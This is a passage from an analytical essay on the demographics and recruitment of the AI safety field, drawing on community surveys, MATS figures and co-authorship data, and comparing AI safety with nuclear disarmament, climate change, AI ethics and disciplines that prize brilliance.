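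MIRI changed more than any of them. In 2020 it told supporters that the research programme it had announced in 2017 had largely fallen short of its hopes. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed before someone built a dangerous system. A reader replying to Gillen in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* takes a stark version of this position, arguing that the main hope is for nobody to build superhuman AI until much wiser researchers exist, which could take centuries.

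MIRI's leaders had chosen to work on mathematics when hardly anyone else would, and had required their recruits to enjoy it. They later gave it a much smaller role because they had revised their estimates of how much time was left and how fast the mathematics would advance. Their view of the danger had not changed. This is good evidence that people who like abstract work will not always find a reason to keep doing it.

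However, it applies better to MIRI's leaders than to its staff. MIRI's agent foundations researchers left in 2024, and some of them continued similar work elsewhere. In the discussion of *The Field of AI Alignment*, a theorist whom MIRI had previously funded wrote that the goals of agent foundations were still essential to any serious approach. The theorist also thought that MIRI had paid too little attention to existing research, and that when it effectively declared defeat, many people wrongly concluded that the whole approach was hopeless.

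Hubinger, Leike and Christiano are a poor sample of the field because well-known researchers can get funding for whatever they choose to work on. A newcomer whose six-month grant is about to run out has much less freedom to change direction.

### What else favoured experiments

Two people in the discussion of Wentworth's essay described such pressures from experience. A junior researcher was much happier after they stopped trying to produce as many papers as possible, and said they would have stopped sooner if short-term grants had not required visible progress. They still thought one good paper was worth having, because it shows that a person can do the work. Another had spent months at a time on the hard version of the alignment problem, alone and without funding, and had burned out each time. Neither mentioned being attracted by an easy argument. Both described being unable to afford the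 research they wanted to do, which supports Wentworth's account of Alice and Bob better than his account of student clubs.

Jobs at AI companies had a similar effect. Three of the 17 interviewees complained that AI safety was too close to these companies, whose employees may come to want their own company to build advanced AI first. A company also has models, computers and engineers, so its safety team will tend to do research that uses them. A theorist who joins could therefore become an experimenter without changing their beliefs about AI risk.

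The timing counts against the idea that easier courses caused the field's shift to empirical work. A reader of *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* dates that shift to around 2021. Ngo aimed the *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* at people with a wide range of backgrounds, but the course still covered theory after that date. *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, by Reynolds, records that participants in early 2023 could choose agent foundations instead of governance for the seventh week. According to a reader of Wentworth's essay, BlueDot Impact had dropped the module entirely by the time the essay appeared. The syllabus therefore seems to have changed after the research did. It may since have reinforced the shift, because newcomers who never read about agent foundations are unlikely to choose to work on it.

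The machine learning route that opened in 2016 is more likely to have influenced the field. It brought in people who already knew how to run experiments, and they started before large language models made experimental work attractive to nearly everyone. Background probably helps explain who took up this work first, but it explains much less about why people with such different training later did the same.

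Some of Wentworth's critics thought the shift came too late. One called agent foundations "a castle in the clouds" and considered the delay in turning to real models the community's biggest mistake. The same critic objected that theorists sometimes assume unlimited computing power. A defender of theory replied that machine learning researchers do the same when they prove that a large enough neural network can approximate almost any function. Simplifying assumptions are common in the technical sciences, so finding them in MIRI's papers does not show that the entry argument selected unusually abstract thinkers.

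LessWrong users were still divided over Wentworth's essay when they reviewed the site's 2024 posts around the beginning of 2026. One reviewer rated it harmful on balance. They pointed out that the field was growing every year, including many agent foundations approaches, and thought that much of what Wentworth called searching under the streetlight was a sensible preference for problems people could make progress on. They suspected that he mostly disliked other researchers' taste. Another reviewer now found his account of student recruitment and flinching insightful, but believed that people with well-developed taste could do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at solving alignment.

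The growth the first reviewer describes suggests that theory has declined mainly as a share of the field. Theorists can still enter the field through MATS's theory track.

Kidd agreed that new researchers should not have to write competitive grant applications so early, and wanted some of them to have one or two years of unconditional funding to explore different directions. To help separate the effects of money and background, a programme could award such grants by lottery among equally qualified people and check whether the winners took up harder or more theoretical problems than the losers. A large difference would mean that short grants had been influencing what people worked on. If physicists and machine learning graduates still chose different problems when both had secure funding, their training would be the more likely cause.

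## What surveys say about who is in the field, 2018 to 2026

Claims about what sort of person joins AI safety are usually based on personal experience of people in the field. In spring 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company with its own alignment research programme, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 people in effective altruism (EA), and reported the results in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. The company recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Alignment researchers were eligible if they currently had a grant, and EAs if they spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause.

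AE Studio intended the EA survey for people who were not doing technical alignment work. These people are a more useful comparison than the general public, because most have presumably heard the case for AI risk and chosen to work on something else.

| | Alignment researchers | EAs |
|---|---|---|
| Men for every woman | almost 9 | about 2 |
| Age | Most under 30 | Most over 30 |
| Involved for two years or more | 40% | 65% |
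| Politically progressive to some extent | 55% | 80% |
| Conservative | 4 people | 2 people |

### Who answered

One person gave up on the survey partway through because it was long and asked about things that didn't interest them. They guessed that the people who finished would be junior and not very involved. AE Studio replied that the survey took about 15 minutes, that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding, and that about 75% had been doing the work for over a year. Some respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Redwood Research, but none named MIRI or Google DeepMind as their employer. Eighteen percent said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, which would be about 22 people, so some of the organisations were probably very small.

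There is better evidence that one programme's members were over-represented. One respondent, who was not sure they deserved to be called an alignment researcher, had heard about the survey in the chat channel of AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers. The camp's funding was in doubt at the time, so the $40 donation was a strong reason to take part. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports donations of $3,720, of which $1,480 went to the camp. That means 37 of the 93 people whose choice counted, or 40%, picked it. This is a large share for one small organisation, but it doesn't measure membership, because some may simply have wanted to rescue a programme they had never attended.

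To check whether this mattered, the same respondent compared people who had published a paper with people who hadn't. Their personality scores seemed much the same, but about 55% of those with a paper supported pausing AI, compared with about 75% of those without.

A bigger problem is that the two samples came through different channels. Surveys of the two websites' communities, also from 2024, show much the same contrasts as AE Studio's samples. Counting only men and women, about 13% of respondents to the LessWrong survey were women, compared with 28% in the EA Survey. Libertarians were 28% of the LessWrong respondents who gave their politics, but 7% of the EAs. Some of the apparent difference between alignment researchers and EAs may therefore be a difference between readers of LessWrong and readers of the EA Forum.

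### Temperament and moral values

Psychologists often describe personality using the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness (warmth and willingness to cooperate), conscientiousness (diligence and order), neuroticism (a tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions) and openness (interest in new ideas and experiences).

AE Studio found that both effective altruists (EAs) and alignment researchers scored above the general public on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion. EAs were also more agreeable than the public, while alignment researchers were about average. EAs scored higher than alignment researchers on both agreeableness and conscientiousness, by roughly a third of a standard deviation judging from the test statistics. If we picked one person at random from each group, the EA would be more agreeable only about 60% of the time.

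AE Studio suggested that sensitivity to negative emotion may be part of what draws people to these causes, which is plausible because worriers might find it easier to take warnings about catastrophe seriously. But Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that runs the EA Survey, found something close to the opposite. The roughly 1,500 people who answered the survey's personality questions in 2018 were less extraverted, less agreeable and less neurotic than AE Studio's EAs. The men among them in their twenties and thirties were less neurotic than other men their age, by a little under 0.4 of a standard deviation.

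The wording of the questions probably explains some of the disagreement. Rethink Priorities asked people whether they were "critical, quarrelsome" and counted a yes against their agreeableness. EAs tended to call themselves sympathetic and warm, but a good number also called themselves quarrelsome. AE Studio's questions on agreeableness had no such item. Its respondents were also unusually active, and in 2018 people who spent more than five hours a week on EA tended to describe themselves more favourably overall. This may reflect a real difference in personality or a stronger wish to make a good impression.

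Rethink Priorities also compared respondents with people of the same age and sex. Answers to personality questions vary by age and sex on average, so a young and mostly male group would differ from the public even if its members were typical for their age and sex. Conscientiousness is the only trait on which both organisations reported that EAs scored above the public, and Rethink Priorities found this only among younger men and older women. AE Studio's sample of 125 is the only measurement of alignment researchers' temperament.

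AE Studio measured moral values with a questionnaire covering traditionalism, compassion and liberty. EAs and alignment researchers both scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion, but EAs scored higher on compassion and alignment researchers scored higher on liberty. The difference could reflect the causes they had chosen, since much EA work helps poor people or animals directly. It could also reflect the larger number of libertarians on LessWrong. The classic argument doesn't require a strong attachment to liberty, and many people who accept it want governments to restrict AI.

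AE Studio then used an algorithm to predict alignment researchers' opinions from their psychological scores, and it did better than chance. The liberty score was the most useful for predicting whether someone supported a pause, which makes sense. The self-control score was the most useful for predicting whether someone saw promise in controlling AI, which is more surprising. With 125 people and many possible pairs of scores and opinions, a few surprising results are likely to appear by accident. Even reliable predictions would explain why people in the field disagree with each other, but very little about why they joined.

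### Opinions about the work

The alignment researchers rated evaluations (tests of what AI models can or will do) and interpretability as the most promising kinds of research. Methods of changing a model's goals or behaviour came next, followed by plans to have AI solve alignment, and then theory. Respondents guessed this order correctly when AE Studio asked what their colleagues thought. MATS reported broadly similar preferences among applicants for its summer 2024 programme and mentors interested in it.

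If the entry argument were still selecting people who like abstraction, we would expect more of them to favor theory. But about 60% of the alignment sample had been involved for less than two years, so they joined when experiments already dominated the field. Their answers are weak evidence about people who joined in 2005 or 2015. AE Studio also suspected that researchers preferred evaluations and interpretability because they could make quick, measurable and prestigious progress there, which is similar to Wentworth's complaint about the streetlight effect.

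EAs overestimated how much their community valued high intelligence by a factor of about 2.5, and underestimated how much it valued hard work, collaboration and people skills. Alignment researchers made the same mistake to a lesser degree. Such beliefs could affect recruitment even if nobody finds the argument difficult. The Singularity Institute's organisers noticed in 2009 that people who think only brilliance counts may never apply. Similar beliefs are associated with low shares of women in some academic fields. AE Studio surveyed only people who had joined despite their beliefs, so it could not count those who stayed away.

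Women in the alignment sample were more likely than men to want the field to draw on more disciplines. They were slightly less likely to think that alignment researchers need a background in computer science, mathematics, physics or engineering, or to see alignment as a matter of controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. However, men outnumbered women 9 to 1, so these comparisons rely on about a dozen women, and one or two different answers could change the results.

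In a larger sample from MATS, made up of the 719 applicants to two of its later programmes who gave their gender, women were more interested than men in AI governance and in cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems and people can work together, while men were more interested in how neural networks work internally. MATS suggested that this follows from what men and women had studied before. That seems likely, and it means that adding more routes into governance would probably change the field's sex ratio even if the argument for entering it stayed the same.

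### Nine men to one woman, compared with what?

Most people could not apply for a job in technical alignment, so the professions that applicants come from are a better comparison for the 9 to 1 ratio than the general population. In the discussion of AE Studio's results, MATS gave figures for its own programmes and rough figures for the professions it recruits from. The table converts all of them into women's share of the men and women in each group.

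| Group | Women |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | about 40% |
| AE Studio's EAs, 2024 | about 33% |
| MATS applicants, summer 2024 | 28% |
| EA Survey, 2024 | 28% |
| Software engineering | about 20% |
| Physics | about 20% |
| MATS fellows, winter 2023–24 | 20% |
| MATS applicants, winter 2023–24 | 18% |
| LessWrong survey, 2024 | 13% |
| AE Studio's alignment researchers, 2024 | about 10% |
| MATS mentors, winter 2023–24 | 8% |

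MATS gave no source for its figures for mathematics, physics and software engineering, so they are only a guide. If they are about right, the share of women among the winter MATS fellows was the same as in software engineering, so there is no gap for the difficulty of the argument to explain. The share is lower among AE Studio's alignment researchers. Men would have to be about 2.25 times as likely as women to move from software engineering into alignment to turn a ratio of 4 men to 1 woman into 9 to 1. Machine learning authors are probably more male than software engineers in general, and if so, the true difference in how likely men and women are to move into alignment is smaller.

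A factor of 2.25 is close to the ratio of 2 in the worked example at the beginning, so a modest difference in how men and women respond to each step could produce the remaining gap. Recruiting through LessWrong could also produce it. Only 24% of respondents to LessWrong's 2024 survey called themselves members of the AI alignment community without qualification. Even if every woman who responded belonged to the other 76%, women would be only about 15% of that group. LessWrong's readers are therefore mostly male even outside the AI alignment community, and a field that recruits from them will start with few women.

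The ratio of men to women also changed too quickly for difficulty to explain it well. Women's share of MATS applicants rose from 18% to 28% between the winter and summer programmes, and the argument cannot have become much easier in a few months. More women may apply for a summer programme because it fits around university terms, or MATS may have advertised in different places. Selection for the winter programme did not reduce women's share, which was 18% among applicants and 20% among fellows. In AE Studio's alignment sample, the ratio was nearer 5 to 1 among people with less than six months' experience, although there can't have been many of them.

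The mentors are the most male group in the table. Most entered the field earlier, when it was smaller and more dependent on LessWrong, so their gender ratio may reflect who was recruited then. But women may also have been more likely to leave, and the two explanations cannot be separated using a survey taken at one point in time.

### How people first got involved

The 2024 EA Survey covers recruitment channels in more detail, although its 2,078 respondents were in EA generally and many had nothing to do with AI. They most often named a personal contact (18%), followed by 80,000 Hours (16%) and a book, article or blog post (13%). The 80,000 Hours figure is probably a little high because the organisation also told people about the survey. It falls to 11.5% when respondents who came to the survey through 80,000 Hours are excluded.

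| Where they first heard of EA | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | about 25% | 15% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 14% |
| Local or university group | 11% | 7% |
| Astral Codex Ten (a blog popular with rationalists) | 3% | 10% |
| LessWrong | 4% | 8% |
| Podcast | 4% | 8% |

Men were more likely to arrive through long blog posts, and women through people they knew. Past EA Surveys allow a rough check of whether the rationalist blogs kept women out, perhaps because of their length or style. In 2014, 39% of respondents had first heard of EA through LessWrong, but by 2024 the figure was below 10%. Over the same decade, women's share of all respondents rose only from 22.5% to 26.3%. Replacing one very male channel with others seems to have made only a small difference, so an easier introduction may not be enough to balance the field.

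Highly engaged EAs were also more likely to say that contact with other EAs had been important in getting them involved (61%, compared with 27% of the less engaged). We would expect this if friendship determines who joins more than argument does, but also if people joined for other reasons and then made friends at work. Among respondents whose answers Rethink Priorities could classify, about 31% had first heard of EA through active outreach such as an advertisement or a talk, 24% through something EAs had made, and 45% through neither.

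The ways people find LessWrong have changed less. LessWrong's *Surveys* lists community surveys since 2009, and the latest results it includes are from 2024, when 279 people took part. Of those who said how they had found the site, 22% named Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, 17% a link from Astral Codex Ten or its predecessor, and 13% a friend. Of the 42 people who had joined within the past year, 8 had still come through the novel, nearly ten years after Yudkowsky finished it.

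In the 2024 survey, 41% of respondents had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, up from 23% in 2011. But the number of respondents had fallen from 1,090 to 279, so the difference may only mean that casual readers had stopped answering. About 13% of respondents in 2024 had found a job or an employee through the community. Someone who reads LessWrong every day will therefore hear about vacancies and meet the people who fill them, as well as learn the arguments.

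### Education and age

Almost 30% of the EAs who named a university in 2024 had attended one of the world's top 25, and nearly 80% had attended one of the top 200. Oxford was the most common, followed by Cambridge and Harvard. This might be because a difficult argument appeals most to people who do well in exams. But EA organisations also concentrated their outreach on these universities, so students at less famous ones may never have heard the argument.

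People in AI safety have less formal education than machine learning researchers. Doctoral students were the largest group among the researchers Gates interviewed, whereas only about a tenth of the MATS fellows in 2023 and early 2024 had finished a doctorate, as had 9% of LessWrong's respondents in 2024. Many of these fellows and respondents were young and may have finished one since. Still, whatever effect the argument had on who joined, people in AI safety did not end up with more formal qualifications than machine learning researchers.

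In 2024, 58% of LessWrong's users worked or studied in some branch of computing, 6% in mathematics, and 1.5% each in physics and philosophy. Programmers far outnumber mathematicians on the site, but they also do in the wider workforce, so mathematicians may be as over-represented as programmers. The figures fit both the view that technical jobs attract technical people and the view that a long abstract argument attracts people who like proofs.

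Respondents to the survey could also report their IQ. Only 66 of the 279 did, and their average was 137. People who were disappointed with their score may have been less likely to report it.

The youth of alignment researchers needs little special explanation, since doctoral students in machine learning are also mostly in their twenties, and short grants and fellowships suit people without families to support. Effective altruists had a median age of 31 in 2024, up from 25 in 2014, and the average age at which people first got involved rose from about 25 in the oldest cohorts to about 28 in the newest. If the argument for AI risk appealed mainly to students with time to read, we would not expect newer recruits to be older, unless other ways of joining had become more important.

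### Who worries about AI

AE Studio reported in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* that the EAs it surveyed rated AI risk a less promising cause than global health or animal welfare. They gave it 3.84 out of 5 on average, but guessed that other EAs would give it 4.43. In the EA Forum discussion, David Moss of Rethink Priorities objected that AI risk and biosecurity had the highest priority in much larger samples of more than 500 people working for EA organisations and more than 800 doing direct work on a cause. He thought the community was divided, with the most engaged people favouring causes that affect the long-term future.

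AE Studio replied that it had asked how promising each cause was, while Rethink Priorities had asked how many resources each should get. Someone can rate every cause as promising but can't make every cause the top priority. AE Studio's sample may matter more, because AE Studio had directed people in technical alignment to the other survey, which removed many of the EAs who cared most about AI. Of the 164 donations that its EA respondents directed, 63 went to two animal welfare funds and charities, and 17 went to the main fund for the long-term future.

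The newest results support Moss on the importance of AI, though animal welfare has risen in priority too. *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization* reports that AI risk and global health were the two highest priorities, followed by biosecurity and animal welfare, and that AI risk had risen since the previous survey. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* gives the number of respondents as roughly 1,850.

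*EA Survey cause prioritization*, which uses data from 2022 and 2023, comes closer to showing who accepts the argument. It reports that highly engaged, male, white and younger respondents were each more likely to prioritize long-term causes over present-day ones, after adjusting for the other characteristics. All the respondents had already joined EA, so differences in who hears about EA cannot fully explain this result. Something about the case for long-term causes, or about the people who make it, appeals more to men.

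These results may have causes other than the difficulty of the arguments. Long-term causes also include pandemics and nuclear war, whose dangers are clear without a multi-step argument. Engaged respondents may have spent longer studying the arguments, but they also spend more time with people who accept them, and a reader of AE Studio's results noted that many EA jobs are in AI safety. Moss suggested that the two camps might differ in their attitudes to different kinds of evidence, as machine learning researchers and people in AI safety may do.

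### What is left for difficulty to explain

If hard arguments select people who enjoy them, the relevant trait is need for cognition. People who score high on it enjoy solving problems and thinking abstractly, and prefer difficult tasks to easy ones. In the 2018 EA Survey, 1,511 people answered four questions about it and scored well above samples of the general public in Britain and the United States. Men tend to score higher than women, but Rethink Priorities doubted that the large number of men among the respondents could explain the whole difference.

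This is the best evidence in any of these surveys that something like conceptual difficulty mattered. But it compares EAs in general with the public, and in 2018 many EAs had joined to support malaria nets or animal charities, for which the argument is much shorter. Within EA, personality had only small associations with people's choice of cause. The one that Rethink Priorities highlighted for long-term causes was that people less inclined to perspective-taking, the habit of imagining how things look to someone else, were slightly more likely to favour the long term. Rethink Priorities did not report a similar link for need for cognition, although we would expect one if the length of the AI argument affected who accepted it.

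The political skew is even harder to attribute to the difficulty of the arguments. AE Studio found only four conservatives among the alignment researchers it surveyed, though conservatives can follow the claim that a capable machine would resist being switched off as well as progressives can. Universities have a similar imbalance, and so does EA, where 70% of survey respondents in 2024 were on the left and 4.5% on the right. People who hear about AI safety from friends at a university will mostly have progressive friends.

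After these comparisons, the difficulty of the arguments could still explain part of the roughly twofold gap between alignment researchers and software engineers in the ratio of men to women, and perhaps some of the taste for abstract thought. Surveys that reach people only after they have joined can't show whether it does. Rethink Priorities acknowledged the same limit for neuroticism, because it couldn't tell whether calm people were more likely to join EA or anxious people more likely to leave. To find out, it would need to measure the same people over several years, including those who drop out. For AI safety, the first measurement would have to come before people had heard the argument.

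## Comparison with fields that have simpler entry arguments

Another way to test whether difficult arguments narrowed the range of people who work on AI safety is to look at fields whose case can be made in one sentence. If those fields also drew a narrow range of people, something other than a difficult argument can narrow a field. The comparison is rough because fields also differ in age, funding and many other respects.

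### Nuclear disarmament

The entry argument for nuclear arms control after August 1945 was that a single bomb could destroy a city, and that there would be many more bombs unless governments agreed to control them. Photographs of Hiroshima made the first point obvious to almost anyone. Yet the Americans who organised first were mostly the physicists and chemists who had built the bomb.

Some of them had started before the harm was visible. In June 1945 a committee of scientists in Chicago, chaired by James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on a city. In July the physicist Leo Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition. Secrecy limited who could take part then, since hardly anyone outside the project knew about the bomb. In the autumn, groups from Chicago, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and New York formed what became the Federation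 of American Scientists. They lobbied for civilian control of atomic energy, which Congress adopted in 1946.

These scientists had reasons to act that other people lacked. They knew the subject, politicians wanted to hear from them, and many felt responsible for what they had made. They were already working together in a few laboratories. None of this depends on the public finding the argument hard.

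Physicians organised much later. In 1961 a group of Boston doctors founded Physicians for Social Responsibility, and the following year they described in the *New England Journal of Medicine* what a nuclear attack on their region would do. The surviving doctors could have done almost nothing for the injured. The articles presented a danger known since 1945 as a problem for medicine. Also in 1961, thousands of American women demonstrated against nuclear tests, which were putting radioactive strontium into children's milk. Each group responded to a version of the danger that affected its own work or family.

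The doctors' delay may have had little to do with how anyone presented the danger, because other things had changed by then. Hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles had made a nuclear war far more destructive. Investigations of suspected communists in the early 1950s had also made campaigning for disarmament a career risk.

AI researchers have joined campaigns with equally simple arguments. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes an open letter, signed by 4,500 AI and robotics researchers, against weapons that select and kill targets by themselves. In 2018, fifty researchers announced a boycott of a South Korean institute because they believed it was helping an arms company build such weapons, and the institute soon said it would not work on them. About 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against their company's work for the American military, and Google decided not to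 renew the contract.

Belfield attributes such successes to a shared culture and to bargaining power. Employers were competing for the few AI specialists and could not easily ignore them. A nurse might find the case against autonomous weapons just as convincing but could not threaten to withhold anything a weapons laboratory needs. Expertise can therefore affect who acts on an argument that everyone understands. However, Belfield studied AI researchers specifically, and some of the letters were meant for them, so the signatures do not show that other people cared less.

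### Climate change

The entry argument for working on climate change is that burning fossil fuels warms the planet and the warming harms people. The science behind it is hard, and few campaigners could check a climate model, which calculates how air, water and heat move around the planet. But they can rely on temperature records and on the agreement of scientists who have checked the models.

Climate research selects for technical training because of the work itself, since a climate modeller needs years of physics and mathematics. The movement around that research is much broader, and even a schoolchild can join a climate strike. Early AI safety did not separate the research from the movement in this way.

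Relying on experts introduces a different selection effect, because listeners have to trust them. In the United States, people's views on climate change depend heavily on which party they support, although the argument is equally hard for both parties' voters. In an interview with MIRI's Muehlhauser (2014), *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, the sociologist Scott Frickel said that good data and a theory to explain them had not been enough in this case. He said that opponents of climate policy had organised first and had blocked it, and that scientists had to become better organised in response.

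The comparison with climate change is also relevant to why people who study threats to humanity chose AI. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. He also calls the case for AI risk the most speculative of any major risk in the book.

People stay worried longest about the risks that are hardest to analyse, which may partly explain why AI ranks so high as a concern. Suppose someone hears of ten possible catastrophes and gives each a 10% chance of being a real threat to humanity's survival. Scientists can study five of them well and five hardly at all. If the 10% is about right, study will on average remove four and a half of the first five from the list. The other five will stay at 10%, because nobody can rule them out. The worry can still be reasonable, since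 a 10% chance of disaster deserves attention until someone shows it is smaller.

This explains which causes people choose, but it could also affect who joins, because weak evidence leaves people close to their first guess. For example, if one person starts by giving a danger a 10% chance of being real and another gives it 0.1%, weak evidence will leave their estimates far apart.

| Evidence | First person ends at | Second person ends at |
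|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times as likely if the danger is real | 99% | 50% |
| Twice as likely if the danger is real | 18% | 0.2% |

Strong evidence gives both of them reason to act. With weak evidence, probably only the first will act, even if both followed every step equally well. The third kind of difficulty described at the beginning, a lack of direct evidence, may therefore have selected less for skill at following long arguments than for people who already found the idea of superhuman machines plausible, such as the transhumanists on Yudkowsky's mailing lists.

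Climate research also has advantages unrelated to its entry argument. Governments have funded it for decades, and universities had departments of meteorology and oceanography long before most people worried about warming, so students could enter the field through an ordinary degree.

### AI ethics

People in AI ethics start from the claim that AI systems already in use treat some people unjustly. *Whose Safety?* traces the field to research that documented discrimination in face analysis, health care and internet search. One study examined a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients.

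Black, Indigenous and other scholars of colour have set much of the research agenda in AI ethics but remain under-represented at its conferences, according to Tafesse in *Blooming in Muddy Waters*. These scholars have the most reason to accept the field's argument, so the argument's difficulty can hardly explain their under-representation. The field's origins are a likelier explanation. *Are AI ethics conferences different and more diverse* describes the field's main conferences as partly rooted in computer science, which has long had too few women and people from ethnic minorities. A field that recruits from computer science will start with the same imbalances, however simple its argument.

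The separation between safety and ethics is easier to measure. To study co-authorship, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 for 216 terms from the two fields, then used a language model to keep only the papers mainly about safety or ethics. They called an author "pure" safety or "pure" ethics if all the matching terms in that author's papers came from one field's list. They then built a co-author network of the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

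Besides counting direct collaborations, Roytburg and Miller measured how many pairs of authors a short chain of co-authors could connect.

| Longest chain allowed | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 links | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 links | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 links | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

With randomly shuffled labels, five links would connect 21.5% of mixed safety-ethics pairs, so the actual 16.9% suggests real separation. But at five links, an ethics author is more likely to be connected to a safety author than to another ethics author, so part of the apparent divide comes from ethics researchers being poorly connected to one another.

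Safety authors are more closely connected than ethics authors, as we would expect if a demanding argument bound them together. Larger teams could also explain this, because each paper connects all its co-authors. There are about 3.4 pure safety authors per pure safety paper and 2.5 pure ethics authors per pure ethics paper, so safety papers probably have more authors.

Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that a few people connect safety and ethics. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields. With shuffled labels the figure is still 53%, so most of this concentration is normal for a network where some people have far more co-authors than others.

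The network provides only limited evidence about the entry argument. Its safety terms include robustness, jailbreaking and interpretability, and many people who work on these may never have encountered the classic argument. It also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where people who accepted that argument had much of their discussion.

Even under the narrower definition that *Whose Safety?* uses, interpretability, attempts to make models misbehave, and training methods for alignment account for 72% of the 2,182 safety papers. Agent foundations has 37 papers. Four subjects closer to the classic argument or to catastrophe (controlling untrustworthy AI, scheming, tests for dangerous abilities, and biological risk) have 28 in total. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers using a broader definition and found that the most common concern was noisy or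 unusual data. They worry that presenting safety as a matter of existential risk will exclude researchers who approach it from other angles. Their review confirms that such researchers exist, but a review of published papers cannot count people who stayed out of the field.

AI safety and AI ethics describe their purposes differently. In *Whose Safety?*, 11% of the safety abstracts mention harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. The method exaggerates this contrast, because the language model was instructed to classify most research on social bias as ethics, and generic mentions of catastrophe did not count as harm to people.

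Safety rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while ethics stayed between 5% and 7%, even though documented discrimination was easy to understand throughout. This suggests that a simple case is not the main thing that attracts researchers. The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, just after capable chatbots reached the public. The chatbots made the case for safety easier to believe, but they also gave researchers new systems to study and companies a reason to hire safety researchers.

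### Disciplines that prize brilliance

Most academic subjects have no entry argument like the one for AI safety. A student can choose physics because they find it interesting and expect to be good at it. Beliefs about who can be good at a subject may therefore affect who joins, and researchers have measured these beliefs across many disciplines.

Sarah-Jane Leslie, Andrei Cimpian and two colleagues reported the best-known results in *Science* in January 2015. They asked academics in 30 disciplines at American universities how much success in their field depended on a raw talent that nobody can teach. Disciplines whose members believed this more strongly awarded a smaller share of their doctorates to women. Leslie and colleagues argued that people associate brilliance with men, which makes such fields less welcoming to women.

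Their main statistical model also included working hours, how selective the field was, whether it was a science, and whether the work involved analysing systems more than understanding people. In that model, a field that scored one standard deviation higher on the belief had a share of women about 0.56 standard deviations lower.

Ginther and Kahn (2015), in *Comment on "Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines"*, suspected that mathematics was the real cause. For 28 of the fields, they added applicants' average mathematical and verbal scores on the Graduate Record Examination, an American admissions test, and the ratio of the two scores. The effect of the belief in brilliance then almost disappeared. Cimpian and Leslie (2015), in *Response to Comment on "Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions"*, objected that the ratio repeats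 information already in the two scores. A model with all three cannot separate their effects, and this one gave an absurd result, in which a change of one standard deviation in the ratio went with a change of 17 in women's share.

| Model | Effect of the belief on women's share | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 30 fields | −0.56 | below 0.01 |
| Ginther and Kahn, both scores and their ratio | −0.16 | not significant |
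| The same, giving fields with more respondents more weight | −0.03 | 0.89 |
| Ginther and Kahn, weighted, without the ratio | −0.32 | 0.13 |
| Cimpian and Leslie, both scores, equal weights | −0.38 | 0.037 |
| Cimpian and Leslie, both scores, precise averages weighted more | −0.40 | 0.036 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the belief had no effect. Cimpian and Leslie are right about the ratio. The belief remained significant in all 22 models they tried in which they considered the overlap between measures acceptable, although the overlap in two of these was slightly or well above their own limit. But Ginther and Kahn's fourth model in the table leaves out the ratio, and its p-value is still above the usual threshold of 0.05. The last three estimates are close together, and with only 28 fields, the choice of weights determines which side of the threshold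 they fall on. Mathematics probably explains around a third of the original association.

Even the rest need not mean that the belief keeps women out, because members of a field that has always had few women might come to describe its successful people as geniuses. Hannak, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Field-Specific Ability Beliefs as an Explanation for Gender Differences*, examined the direction of the effect by following more than 86,000 academics through public career profiles. Women were under-represented among people who entered fields that prize brilliance and over-represented among those who left. The prejudice against women that academics in each field reported accounted for part of the pattern. The study is much larger than the original, but its ratings of the fields come from the same 2015 survey, and Cimpian is an author of both.

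The proposed link through childhood stereotypes has less support. A 2017 study found that by age six, American girls were less likely than boys to pick someone of their own sex as "really, really smart". Li and Bates (2025), in *Boys are smart (and really dull and pretty average)*, tested 737 children in China and Britain. In their first study, 64% of girls and 67% of boys chose their own sex, and most children in both groups chose a man as the "really, really slow-minded" person. Children's answers about brilliance also did not predict which careers interested them. These findings cast doubt on one explanation of the 2015 result but do not affect the correlation itself, because adults may hold a stereotype that these children did not.

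The most useful part of this research for AI safety is the distinction between how hard a field is and how hard people believe it is. Philosophy and psychology share much of their subject matter, yet women received 27% of American doctorates in philosophy in 2020 and 72% in psychology. Leslie and colleagues also found no significant link between women's share of a field and its applicants' overall test scores. Fields with similarly able students can therefore differ in their reputation for requiring genius.

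An argument's difficulty affects people who try to follow it, but believing that it is difficult can stop people from trying at all. Yudkowsky's 2002 page for programmers may have discouraged people in this way, and a shorter argument would not get them to try.

AI safety may have inherited both its emphasis on brilliance and its shortage of women from the profession where it recruits. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that women make up roughly 10% to 20% of machine learning researchers, and that they are a smaller share of authors on industry papers than on academic ones. Women make up about 10% of AE Studio's alignment sample, which is at the bottom of that range. When AI safety is compared with machine learning instead of software engineering, the gap in women's share that the difficulty of AI risk arguments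 could explain is smaller and may be zero.

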